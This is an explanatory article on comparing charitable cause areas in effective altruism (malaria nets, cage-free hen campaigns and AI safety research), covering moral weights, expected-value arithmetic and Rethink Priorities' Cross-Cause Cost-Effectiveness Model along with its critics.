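# Cross-cause prioritization: comparing AI risk with global health and animal welfare

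## What is being compared, and why it is hard

Cross-cause prioritization means comparing specific charitable projects from different fields on one scale, to find where the next dollar would do the most good. The practice comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to decide how to do good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement's beginnings to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists usually sort their giving into three fields, called cause areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI.

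A donor with $1,000 might give it to a charity that buys mosquito nets, a group campaigning against cages for laying hens, or researchers looking for ways to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Specialists in each area can defend their own option, but it is hard to say how much good each option does in terms that also apply to the other two.

### What $1,000 buys

Nets are the easiest to count. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's web page *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity has raised $1.14 billion, funded 474 million nets and protected 853 million people. That is roughly $2.40 a net, so $1,000 pays for a little over 400 nets, enough for about 750 people.

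Most of those people would have survived without a net. Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built models covering all three cause areas, puts the cost of saving a life through this charity at $3,000 to $5,000 in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*. At $4,000 a life, the donor's $1,000 saves a quarter of a life. The fraction makes sense only as an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of saving one child and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody give an expected value of 0.25 lives saved.

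Health economists also want to count illness, and to give more credit for saving a child than for adding a few months to a long life. They use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. If the child would go on to live 60 healthy years (a round number for illustration), the donation averts 15 DALYs. For comparison, the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set its current bar for health grants at a year of healthy life for $100, or 10 DALYs per $1,000, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

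Cage-free campaigners press supermarket and restaurant chains to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and one promise can change conditions for a great many birds. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the funder's farm-animal grants with improving the lives of over 3 billion animals, largely through such corporate commitments. The natural unit for this work is a year of suffering that a hen avoids. A DALY measures only human health, so results in the two units cannot yet be compared directly.

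AI safety research aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can count the lives it saves, because success means that a disaster doesn't happen, and it might not have happened anyway. To match the nets, the $1,000 would have to save a quarter of a life in expectation. With about eight billion people alive today, that means lowering the probability of extinction by 0.25 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 32 billion. In proportion, a $1 billion programme would have to lower it by about 0.003 percentage points. Some people think that target is easy to reach and others think it is fanciful, and no trial can settle the disagreement.

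Modellers handle uncertain inputs like this one with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a range of possible values, and a computer draws a value for each at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a model of a large AI grant is run 10,000 times, and the grant saves 1,000 lives in each of ten runs. The average is one life saved per run, even though the grant changes nothing in the other 9,990.

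### Ranking areas and ranking projects

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse. Cause prioritization ranks whole areas, as when a foundation decides that AI risk deserves more money than animal welfare. Within-cause prioritization ranks projects in one area, for instance by comparing bed nets with malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritization ranks projects regardless of area, for instance by comparing bed nets with a cage-free campaign or an AI policy grant.

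Effective altruists mostly work in two steps. They first divide money among cause areas by roughly judging how large, tractable, and neglected each problem is. Specialists then look for the best projects within each area, using that area's own measures and standards of evidence.

It makes sense to compare options within a single cause area because many of the worst unknowns cancel out. Someone comparing two hen welfare campaigns doesn't need to know how much a hen's suffering matters, since that unknown multiplies the value of both. Someone choosing between two AI projects can often do so without knowing whether dangerous systems are five years away or fifty.

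Rethink Priorities argues that judging a cause area as a whole can mislead, because donors pay for projects, and projects within an area differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, in their risk of doing nothing or causing harm, and in how soon their benefits arrive. According to Davis, Ord argued that some global health programmes are 15,000 times as cost-effective as others. In a hypothetical case, a donor with $3 million is choosing among six projects that can each absorb $1 million. The three in area A produce 100, 10 and 1 units of good per dollar, and the three in area B produce 60, 50 and 40. Area B has the higher average, 50 against 37, so a donor who picks the better area funds all of B and gets 150 million units. Ranking the projects individually would lead the donor to fund the best of A and the top two of B, which produce 210 million.

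Timing adds to the problem, because the value of the next dollar falls as money comes in. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, doubling what it would pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. A division of money based on last year's returns can soon be out of date. The two steps need not be rigid, though, since Coefficient Giving describes its method as trying to equalize the return on the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas".

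The movement's history is also in dispute. Rethink Priorities attributes a good deal of the focus on these three areas to which research was available and to the cities and academic circles early members lived in. Others in the movement reply that its founders did compare causes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that now concentrates on global health, looked early on at standard causes such as education, found the evidence unpromising, and quickly settled on global poverty. It may have settled too quickly, as the later move into animal welfare and existential risk suggests. Even so, its approach was very different from the usual view in philanthropy that causes can't be compared and donors should follow their passion. Rethink Priorities' researchers largely accept this about the early years, but they object that many analysts now work for institutions that can fund only one area.

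Rethink Priorities estimates that cross-cause work made up 2% of effective altruism's prioritization effort in 2025. It used staff pages and some short conversations to estimate how many full-time posts ten organisations devoted to each task, mostly as of March that year. The totals were about 198 posts for within-cause work, 19.5 for ranking causes and just under 4 for cross-cause comparison, of which 3.3 were at Rethink Priorities itself.

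Several of the entries are judgment calls. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours had about one staff position devoted to cross-cause questions, but the researchers counted all its staff as within-cause after it announced that it would concentrate on AI. Counting that position as cross-cause raises the cross-cause share only from 1.8% to 2.2%. A deeper objection is that the categories depend on how narrowly causes are defined. If farmed and wild animals are separate causes, comparing them becomes cross-cause work. The researchers answer that such a comparison still doesn't show how either ranks against nuclear security. The count also leaves out the private reasoning of individual donors, and it doesn't show how much effort would be right. It is still convincing evidence that very few people do this work for a living.

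### Where the money goes

Global health has the clearest recent funding figures. GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, and it expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). Much of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the funder's total commitments for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for expanded malaria work.

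Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of total giving of over $1 billion. The research figures exclude its spending on AI policy. Smaller funders can be more concentrated. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of 89 recommended organisations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) put 86% of its 2025 money into AI and 7% into biosecurity.

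Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile source, uses a public grants database to split all of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants by cause. Of about $840 million, it assigns nearly $490 million (58%) to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development. The percentages are rough because the database total is well below the funder's own. They are also quickly becoming outdated, since Coefficient Giving has promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, more than the database shows for all its 2025 grants. Animal welfare almost certainly gets the least of the three areas. On Jacobin's figures, it shares the remaining $200 million with everything else Coefficient Giving supports, and Animal Charity Evaluators, the closest equivalent to GiveWell for animals, moves about $10 million a year.

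Much larger sums may soon be available. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge that Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Moving 1% of the founders' pledge between cause areas would shift $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025.

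The money may come late or not at all. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and quotes a historian of philanthropy who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Coefficient Giving warned in July that the future funding it expects depends on some extremely volatile assets. Yet it is already spending faster because it expects that funding, and has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its own AI and biosecurity investments.

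### Three conversions

To compare nets, hens and AI research, a donor has to decide how much animal welfare is worth relative to human welfare, future people relative to present people, and uncertain benefits relative to reliable ones. As Davis points out, a donor who ignores these questions still answers them implicitly. For example, a donor who gives all $1,000 to nets has treated relieving the hens' suffering as worth less than about 15 years of healthy human life, even if they never considered the comparison.

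Moral weight is the number that converts a year of an animal's suffering into human units. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1,000 spent on the campaign spares hens 1,000 years of suffering, and that a hen's year counts for between 0.01 and 1 of a human's. The campaign is then worth between 10 and 1,000 DALYs. The value of the nets is also uncertain, because the quarter of a life that $1,000 saves is worth 5 DALYs if the person has 20 healthy years left and 20 DALYs if they have 80. The campaign could therefore be anywhere from half as good as the nets to 200 times as good. Better data on egg companies would hardly narrow that range, because most of it comes from uncertainty about moral weight.

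The comparison depends on how many future people a donor counts, and how heavily. The target of one part in 32 billion for AI research counted only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Davis notes that the long-term future could contain trillions of lives. If a donor counts 8 trillion people equally, the $1,000 needs to lower the probability of extinction by only one part in 32 trillion to match the nets. For a donor who gives no weight to people not yet born, the required reduction is still one part in 32 billion, which is a thousand times larger.

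How much reliable benefit a donor would give up for an uncertain one depends on the donor's attitude to risk. Judged by expected value alone, the imaginary AI grant that saved 1,000 lives in ten runs out of 10,000 is as good as saving one person for certain, but many people would prefer the certain rescue. That preference grows stronger if the grant might also do damage. Jacobin repeats a criticism, also made by many effective altruists, that technical safety research tends to make AI systems more capable as well. Suppose that in five more of the 10,000 runs the grant hastens a disaster and costs 1,000 lives. Its expected value drops from one life to half a life, and to zero for a donor who counts each life lost through the grant twice as heavily as each life saved.

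## How the 2023 model compares global health with animal welfare

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM), an online calculator in which donors make these conversions openly. Eight people built it, including Davis and his colleagues Laura Duffy and Derek Shiller. It estimates how much good a project does per $1,000, and is mainly meant to show how a user's assumptions lead to uncertainty about the result. Rethink Priorities calls it inadequate for definitive comparisons. It handles only projects that are fairly easy to quantify, and a neat probability distribution can hide that nobody knows what its upper and lower bounds should be.

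Rethink Priorities is even more wary of its tool's default numbers. The team had hoped to supply values that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't agree on them. When a user questioned some of the results, the team answered that people should put "very little trust in the default parameters". Another user predicted that many people would rely on the defaults anyway.

### One run of the model

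To assess a cage-free campaign, the user first sets a range for each uncertain input. The default is that $1,000 prevents between 160 and 3,600 years of hen suffering. The user also sets the probability that hens are sentient (able to feel anything at all) and their welfare range, which is the distance between the best and worst states they can experience, relative to a human's. The default welfare range for chickens is 0.002 to 0.87.

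The computer then draws 150,000 independent samples from these ranges. One draw might combine 1,500 years of suffering, a sentience probability of 0.8 and a welfare range of 0.3, which multiply to 360 DALY equivalents.

The model also simulates chance events, such as project failure. A project with a 30% chance of failing does so outright in about 45,000 of the 150,000 runs, and in some projects a failure can do harm. Reducing every result by 30% would give the same average, but simulating failures also shows the user how often the money achieves nothing. The CCM reports DALYs per $1,000 instead of the more familiar cost per DALY because the cost per DALY would be infinite in every run that fails.

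One user who ran the cage-free defaults in 2024 got an average of 708 DALY equivalents per $1,000. When the user cut the lower end of the welfare range by a factor of 10,000, the average was 709. It barely changed because the model uses a bell curve for the welfare range, and the curve's centre hardly shifts when its lower end drops from 0.002 to almost zero. With a lognormal curve, which is bell-shaped only when plotted by order of magnitude, the same change would have raised the average, because a wider spread also adds extremely high values. The campaign would then have looked better under a more pessimistic lower bound, which few users would expect.

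Rethink Priorities found that much of the expected value of even fairly ordinary projects comes from rare combinations of extreme values. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on its charts. The model also samples each input independently, although some are probably correlated. For example, the number of farmed shrimp may affect the share a campaign can reach.

A second module estimates the value of research into better health and animal projects. The user sets the chance that a study finds an improvement, the chance that funders act on it, and the amount of money they would move. The module then subtracts the good the research budget would have done if spent on existing projects.

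### The health benchmarks

The CCM takes its estimates of what health charities achieve from GiveWell and other sources, and puts a range around each one to allow for error. One benchmark is cash transfers to poor households. The model estimated that these averted about 2 DALYs per $1,000, but a critic pointed out that GiveWell's figures implied $836 per DALY, or about 1.2 DALYs per $1,000. The CCM had used GiveWell's best guess as the pessimistic end of its range. The model's makers replied that its health figures were somewhat dated and accurate only to within roughly a factor of ten.

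An error of that size matters when ranking health charities, since GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both measure other programmes against cash. It matters less for the comparison with hens, where the gaps are much larger.

Another objection is that the CCM leaves out the indirect effects of aid. By one estimate, each dollar of cash transfers adds $2.50 to the local economy, which might then grow faster. Rethink Priorities replied that projects in every area have side effects, and that the choice of which side effects to include could determine the result.

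### From dollars to hens

For animal projects, the model itself calculates a quantity of animal welfare from the number of animals on farms, the share that a campaign will affect, the improvement in each animal's welfare, how long the change lasts and what the campaign costs. It then uses the probability of sentience and the welfare range to convert that quantity into human units.

The most recent estimate of how many hens a dollar reaches is 10, with a range from 3.6 to 29. It comes from the Cross-Cause Fund, a pooled donation fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, and gives equal weight to two assessments of The Humane League, a leading cage-free campaigner. Animal Charity Evaluators put the group's work at 2 to 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. The Humane League itself reported 2 hens freed per dollar between 2015 and 2024. Rethink Priorities multiplied The Humane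 League's figure by 6 to 15, because a campaign that brings a change forward by several years helps more hens than the group had counted. It then reduced the result by 70%, on the guess that campaigning has become less productive.

Vasco Grilo, who has published many cost-effectiveness estimates on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that both assessments measure the average return on past spending, while a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. Rethink Priorities had also applied its 70% cut to only one of the two assessments. The researchers agreed that the effect of the next dollar is what matters, and said they had not found a better estimate.

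The welfare gain is based on the Welfare Footprint Project's estimates of how many hours hens spend in pain of different intensities. The blogger titotal reconstructed the calculation in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (2024). A caged hen spends 323 hours of her laying life in severe frustration at having nowhere to nest, compared with 16 hours for a cage-free hen. Rethink Priorities counts a year of such "disabling" pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, so the 307 hours saved are worth between 0.07 and 0.35 of a year of healthy hen life. Using middling values and including all the other pains, titotal got about 0.24 of a year per hen. Disabling pain accounts for 80% of that, so the result depends heavily on the number chosen between 2 and 10, which is based on comparing descriptions of hens' pain with descriptions of human illnesses.

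### Where the moral weights come from

The CCM's welfare ranges come from the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project, and *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gave results for 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms.

Because nobody can measure a hen's pain directly, the researchers started from theories about why pleasure and pain evolved, and listed traits that should accompany more intense feelings if those theories are right. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species, and combined the findings in several models. Some traits are physical. For example, painful heat changes a human's heart rate about twice as much as a chicken's. Others concern behaviour, such as whether a mother reacts to her young's distress, which hens do and shrimp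 don't.

The project makes the strong ethical assumptions that only pleasure and pain count towards welfare, that equally intense pleasures and pains count equally, and that it makes no difference whose they are. Under these assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its welfare range multiplied by its probability of sentience. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* puts chickens' probability of sentience at 0.88 on average, and the resulting moral weight for a chicken is about 0.33. An hour's headache for one person would then be about as bad as the same headache for three chickens.

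Critics dispute the method as well as the result. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026) points out that a species can score low merely because few scientists have studied it. It also objects that the main model records traits only as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" even though bonobos have far richer social lives. Fischer accepts both points but notes that correcting the first would raise the figures for fish and flies, while correcting the second would lower some estimates.

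Fischer calls the models toys and says that "no one should trust them on their own". He thinks they make sense only alongside a more general argument that species probably don't differ very much if pleasure and pain are all that matters. The method assumes that species are similar except where there is evidence that they differ. Someone who starts from the opposite assumption will get much lower weights from the same evidence. This makes it hard to treat 0.33 as a measurement, though Fischer is right that the alternatives deserve low confidence too.

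### A worked comparison

As an illustration much simpler than the CCM, suppose a campaign helps 10 hens per dollar for one year each, and the improvement for each hen is worth 0.2 of a healthy hen-year. Then $1,000 yields 10 × 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 2,000 healthy hen-years. At a moral weight of 0.1, that is worth 200 DALY equivalents.

A more useful figure is the break-even moral weight, below which the health charity does more good than the campaign. Cash transfers, at 1.2 DALYs per $1,000, break even at a weight of 1.2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0006. titotal credits the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities, with about 20 DALYs per $1,000, which puts the break-even weight at 0.01. That weight rises to 0.028 if a dollar reaches only 3.6 hens and falls to 0.0034 if it reaches 29.

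Anyone who accepts a weight near 0.33 will therefore prefer helping the hens by a wide margin, and the CCM's main finding on these two areas is the same. Rethink Priorities reports that the most promising animal projects have a much higher expected value than the leading health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty. The advantage is smaller for some animal projects. In titotal's reconstruction, campaigns for chickens raised for meat were only about 10 times as cost-effective as nets, compared with 100 times for the cage-free campaigns.

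### Counting neurons

Many people think a hen's suffering matters, but far less than a third as much as a human's. One way to reach a lower figure is to weight animals by their number of neurons. A chicken has roughly 250 million and a human 86 billion, which gives a chicken a moral weight of about 0.003. That is below the break-even point, so nets rank above hen welfare under this weighting.

| Moral weight of a hen | DALY equivalents per $1,000 in the example | Compared with health charities |
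|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (Moral Weight Project) | 660 | 33 times the nets |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 times the nets |
| 0.01 | 20 | level with the nets |
| 0.003 (neuron count) | 6 | under a third of the nets, 5 times cash |
| 0.0006 | 1.2 | level with cash |

With neuron weights, titotal got 17 DALYs per $1,000, nearly the same as the nets. The difference comes mostly from the number of hens per dollar. He used 25 hens per dollar, which is based on Saulius Šimčikas's 2019 study of campaigns between 2005 and 2018 and includes a 40% cut for falling returns. With the newer estimate of 10, someone who weights animals by neurons should prefer the nets.

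Grilo describes the views in between by taking an animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's and raising that fraction to a power. A power of 0.188 reproduces the welfare ranges in Fischer's later book quite well, and a power of 1 gives plain neuron weighting. Grilo considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. In the worked example, the hens and the nets tie at a power of about 0.79. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2026 model, he wrote that he, Nick Laing, Philip Trammell and William MacAskill all think shrimp matter, but far less than a thousandth as much as humans.

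Rethink Priorities sees little reason to think that neuron counts track the intensity of pain, and argues that giving them more weight would change less than critics expect. When Laing (2024) asked *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Rethink Priorities replied that even a 20% credence in animals having no welfare range would not cut the estimates tenfold, because high values dominate an average. Someone who splits their credence equally between 0.33 and the neuron-count figure of 0.003 gets an average of about 0.17, which makes the campaign worth about 17 times as much as the nets. Even with 95% credence in the neuron-count figure, the average is about 0.02, and the campaign is still worth about twice as much as the nets.

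This is a good reply to people who are unsure and willing to average, but it doesn't answer someone who is nearly certain of the low figure, or who refuses to base the decision on the most animal-friendly theory they find plausible. The model's developers suggest that people who dislike the implications should look for a different objection. The CCM counts only welfare, and a donor may have other reasons to put people first, just as most parents put their own children first.

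### Ants and termites

Another objection is that reforms meant to help hens could matter more for soil insects. In *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites*, Grilo notes that hens outside cages need more feed. Growing it takes more cropland, which holds a different number of ants and termites from the forest or grassland it replaces. Fischer's book estimates a chicken's welfare range at about 5.5 times that of a black soldier fly, and Grilo expects ants and termites to be close to the fly. The effect on insects could therefore outweigh the effect on hens if each extra hen-year adds or removes many more than 5.5 years of ant and termite life, and Grilo's estimates are well above that.

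He doesn't know whether the effect is good or bad. Ants may have good or bad lives, and the cropland might even shrink, since cage-free eggs cost more and people would buy fewer. The effect could also be negligible. Across the neuron-based weights he considers reasonable, a chicken's welfare range is anywhere from 1 to 6 million times an ant's. In *Chicken welfare reforms may be harmful*, his central estimate of the effect on wild arthropods, the group that includes insects and mites, was 3.4 times the benefit to hens, and it could be either a benefit or a harm.

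Duffy replied for Rethink Priorities that its models leave out such indirect effects because researchers have no method for treating them evenly across all projects, and that it would be irresponsible to speculate about the result. Grilo responded that the organisation's 2026 model includes effects more than 500 years away, and that these are hardly more certain. Duffy answered that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, but don't agree on whether more ants would be good.

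In reply, Fischer warns against applying the moral weights method to creatures that are very unlikely to be sentient, such as nematode worms, and says that insects are "fairly close to my limit". This reply works better for worms and mites than for ants, whose nervous systems resemble those of the flies in his book. He also thinks that gathering evidence good enough to generalize about soil animals would cost millions of dollars.

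Grilo's argument gives donors little reason to switch from cage-free campaigns to bed nets, because the people saved by nets also eat food that takes land to grow. In one of his calculations, the effect on ants and termites was about 20 times the benefit to hens from cage-free campaigns, but more than 80,000 times the benefit to people from GiveWell's top charities. If the effect is as likely to be good as bad, it also cancels out in an expected-value calculation, but it remains a serious worry for donors who care more about avoiding harm than about doing good.

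### The debates of 2023 and 2024

The same month the CCM came out, Ariel Simnegar argued on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should move most of its funding for present-day causes from global health to animal welfare. Emily Oehlsen replied for Open Philanthropy that its moral weights, which drew partly on earlier work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, were lower than Rethink Priorities', and that it might revise its weights.

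The funder's older figures were already consistent with Simnegar's conclusion. In 2016 it wrote that if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, corporate campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Two years later, Muehlhauser guessed that a chicken's year was worth between 0.00005 and 10 human years. Together, these figures imply that the campaigns do between 0.5 and 100,000 times as much good per dollar as the health charities. The disagreement with Simnegar was about moral weights and had little to do with the CCM. The model's developers later agreed that its result for animals was unsurprising given the weights they had used.

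Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, resisted for a different reason. It said in reply to Grilo's *Prioritising animal welfare over global health* that it discounts weak evidence heavily, because estimates of a project's impact tend to fall as researchers look more closely. The hen figures fit that pattern, falling from 42 hens per dollar in Šimčikas's study to 25 in titotal's version of the calculation and 10 in the 2026 estimate. Part of the decline may reflect a real drop in impact, though, since campaigners have already won over many of the easiest companies.

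In October 2024 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. Readers voted on a scale and leaned towards animal welfare. Rethink Priorities contributed an analysis that used the CCM and two of its other tools, but declined to give a verdict. In one of those tools, the allocation depended heavily on the size of the budget. It allocated 77% of a $1 million budget to animal welfare, but nearly all of a $100 million budget to global health when returns were assumed to fall very slowly in health and a little faster in animal welfare.

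titotal noticed that the hen campaign was 35 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark in the CCM, 60 times in a report by Duffy and 1,500 times in Grilo's work, although all three used nearly the same sources. Grilo had weighted pain roughly ten times as heavily as Rethink Priorities and had not accounted for diminishing returns. Duffy's report had assumed a longer laying life for caged hens than the pain data did, which spread their suffering over more time and cut the estimated benefit by about 40%. Rethink Priorities defended this assumption as cautious but could not tell whether it had been deliberate.

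titotal could not explain the CCM's own figure. In the course of a long exchange with him, the makers found that the website described the hen input as suffering averted per dollar when the model treated it as per $1,000. The displayed results were unaffected, but anyone who had typed in their own figure per dollar would have got an answer a thousand times too low. The label had been wrong for most of a year.

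## Why estimates for AI risk work vary so widely

One person using the CCM can change its estimate for AI risk work by a factor of millions just by extending the calculation further into the future. By comparison, analysts who used nearly the same sources on hens disagreed by a factor of about 40.

### The extinction calculation

The CCM measures work on extinction risk in years of human life gained or lost. The user divides the future into eras and sets a yearly probability of extinction for each. These probabilities determine how long humanity is expected to last. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average.

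Rethink Priorities' model assumes that a successful project cuts the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades, after which the cut disappears. The benefit therefore comes from getting humanity safely through those decades. Each run of the model randomly determines whether the project affects the risk at all, whether it lowers or raises it, and whether that changes what happens. Usually the project changes nothing, because no disaster was coming or the disaster happens anyway. Occasionally it prevents an extinction and the run adds the years of life that follow, or it backfires and causes one and the run subtracts those years. The model also counts the harm from smaller catastrophes.

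### The AI megaproject

One of the CCM's built-in examples is an "AI Misalignment Megaproject", which spends $8 billion to $20 billion on making advanced AI do what people intend. By default, it has a 2.7% chance of affecting the risk at all. If it does, the effect is good 70% of the time, so the project has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of making things worse.

The project should therefore change the level of risk in about 4,050 of 150,000 runs. One user found that it changed the outcome in less than 0.4% of runs, or fewer than 600. The average was still 154 DALY equivalents per $1,000, about eight times the figure for the nets.

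A critic thought that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Shiller, replying for Rethink Priorities, said that money may not solve the technical problems if they are very hard, and probably isn't needed if they are easy. He added that even if the problems are difficult but solvable, it could be very hard to persuade people to adopt the solutions. He conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, so it was also plausible that the chance of having some effect was higher and the chance of that effect being good was lower.

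The same critic calculated that the project would cut existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century, leaving out the chance of backfire. This is probably a relative cut, though it is easy to misread as 0.6 percentage points, partly because the tool's own text described projects as reducing "absolute existential risk by a factor". Rethink Priorities defines a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk, and the results fit that reading better. If 10 billion people live for another 1,000 years, a cut of 0.6 percentage points for $14 billion is worth about 4,300 years of life per $1,000, nearly 30 times what the user found. A relative cut of 0.6% roughly matches the user's figure if the chance of extinction this century is just under 4%.

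The same relative cut in risk is worth more when the risk is higher, and estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25%, although this also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to work in the field. If we count only people alive today and assume each has 40 years left, the 0.6% cut is worth 1.4 years of life per $1,000 if the risk is 1%, 8 years if it is 6%, and 34 years if it is 25%. The nets provide about 20 years per $1,000, which is more than the cut provides at a risk of 1% or 6% but less than it provides at 25%.

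The 2023 settings are now mostly of historical interest, but Rethink Priorities' 2026 model has a similar weakness. According to its *Methodology*, it is still unclear how to divide extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes, or how far particular projects can reduce it. Small changes in those shares can change where a significant part of the money goes.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose that $10 billion lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, and each has 40 years left, the expected gain is 8 billion × 40 × 0.001 = 320 million years of life, or 32 years per $1,000. If preventing extinction means that humanity survives for another 1,000 years with a population of 10 billion, the expected gain is 10 billion × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 billion years, or 1,000 years per $1,000. The first figure is a little higher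 than the one for nets, while the second is higher even than the 660 for the hen campaign in the earlier example, which uses the Moral Weight Project's value for a hen.

By default, the CCM stops counting in the year 3023 and limits the population until then to what the Earth can support. The team disagreed about this horizon and chose it as a compromise. One user objected that it was far too short for donors who care equally about all future people, and several times too long for those who care mainly about the next few generations.

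Users can move the cutoff. Rethink Priorities then assumes that people settle other star systems, spreading at a constant speed in every direction. The settled region is a sphere, so its population grows with the cube of time. If the region holds 10 billion people after 1,000 years of expansion, it will hold 10 trillion after 10,000 years and 10 quadrillion after 100,000. Over those 100,000 years, this future contains 25 million times as many years of life as 10 billion people living on Earth for 1,000 years. Even if it has a one-in-a-million chance, it adds 25 times as much to the expected value as the thousand years on Earth.

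Doubling the value of each life doubles the result, but doubling the speed of expansion multiplies it by eight, and doubling the time multiplies it by 16. Nobody has good evidence about either the speed or the time, yet Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs mattered more than any others. It also found that allowing for fast expansion made work to prevent extinction look extremely cost-effective, almost regardless of how unlikely such expansion was.

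### Why sampling fails

Rare, enormous outcomes are also hard to find by random sampling. If a project matters in one run in a million, a batch of 150,000 runs will contain no such run about 86% of the time (0.999999^150,000 ≈ 0.86), and the user will see an average of zero. If exactly one run in the batch matters, the average will be nearly seven times too high.

One user ran into this problem with a small project to reduce biological risks. The user set the speed of expansion to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the final era's yearly risk to one in 100 million, but the estimate never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller explained that the runs had probably included smaller catastrophes but no extinctions. When he raised the probability of extinction, the estimate became very large.

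The estimates are even less stable when a project can backfire. With a long horizon, the most extreme run determines the sign of a batch's average, so the average swings between positive and negative from one batch to the next. Shiller estimated that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of batches will have a negative average. The results stabilize only after billions of runs. Another user suggested calculating the chance of averting extinction separately from the value of doing so, which would avoid much of the problem.

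More runs wouldn't fix a missing correlation, though. The CCM draws the speed of space settlement independently of whether a project backfires. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs where a project matters, it helps in 75 and backfires in 25. The future is worth 1,000 units in the ten runs where people settle space quickly and one unit in the rest. If backfires are equally common in both groups, the project's total value is about +5,000 units. If six of the ten fast-settlement runs are backfires, the total is about −2,000, even though the project still helps in 75 of the 100 runs.

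Such a link could exist if, say, very powerful AI made both rapid settlement and botched safety work more likely. Rethink Priorities has no particular evidence of one, but thinks the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the results.

### Objections to the model

One critic expected nearly all future value to come from digital minds and other advanced technology, and feared that Rethink Priorities would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. Shiller agreed that its model underestimates the future. He said users can already set expansion to near the speed of light and the population to a quintillion minds per star, although they can't make the population grow faster than the cube of time.

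He also thought that larger populations would change little, because the expected returns are already enormous once the far future counts, and the donor still has to decide whether to accept a tiny chance of success. Shiller guessed that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite, if it isn't undefined. That would make it hard to rank projects by expected value, because every project with the slightest chance of helping humanity survive would have the same infinite score.

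The defaults also drew criticism because a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, even though the risk of extinction from natural causes is tiny. Shiller replied that much of the project's value came from preventing smaller disasters, and suggested offering several sets of defaults to reflect different views in the community.

The CCM leaves out disasters that would be as bad as extinction without killing everyone, such as a permanent dictatorship. Some people think these make up most of the existential risk. One commenter put the total existential risk at perhaps 30%, but the chance that nobody at all would be left to use the universe's resources at only about 0.1%. The model also can't represent a project that permanently improves humanity's prospects, for instance by helping to build a safe superintelligence. Shiller suggested approximating this by setting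 the risk after the next century very low.

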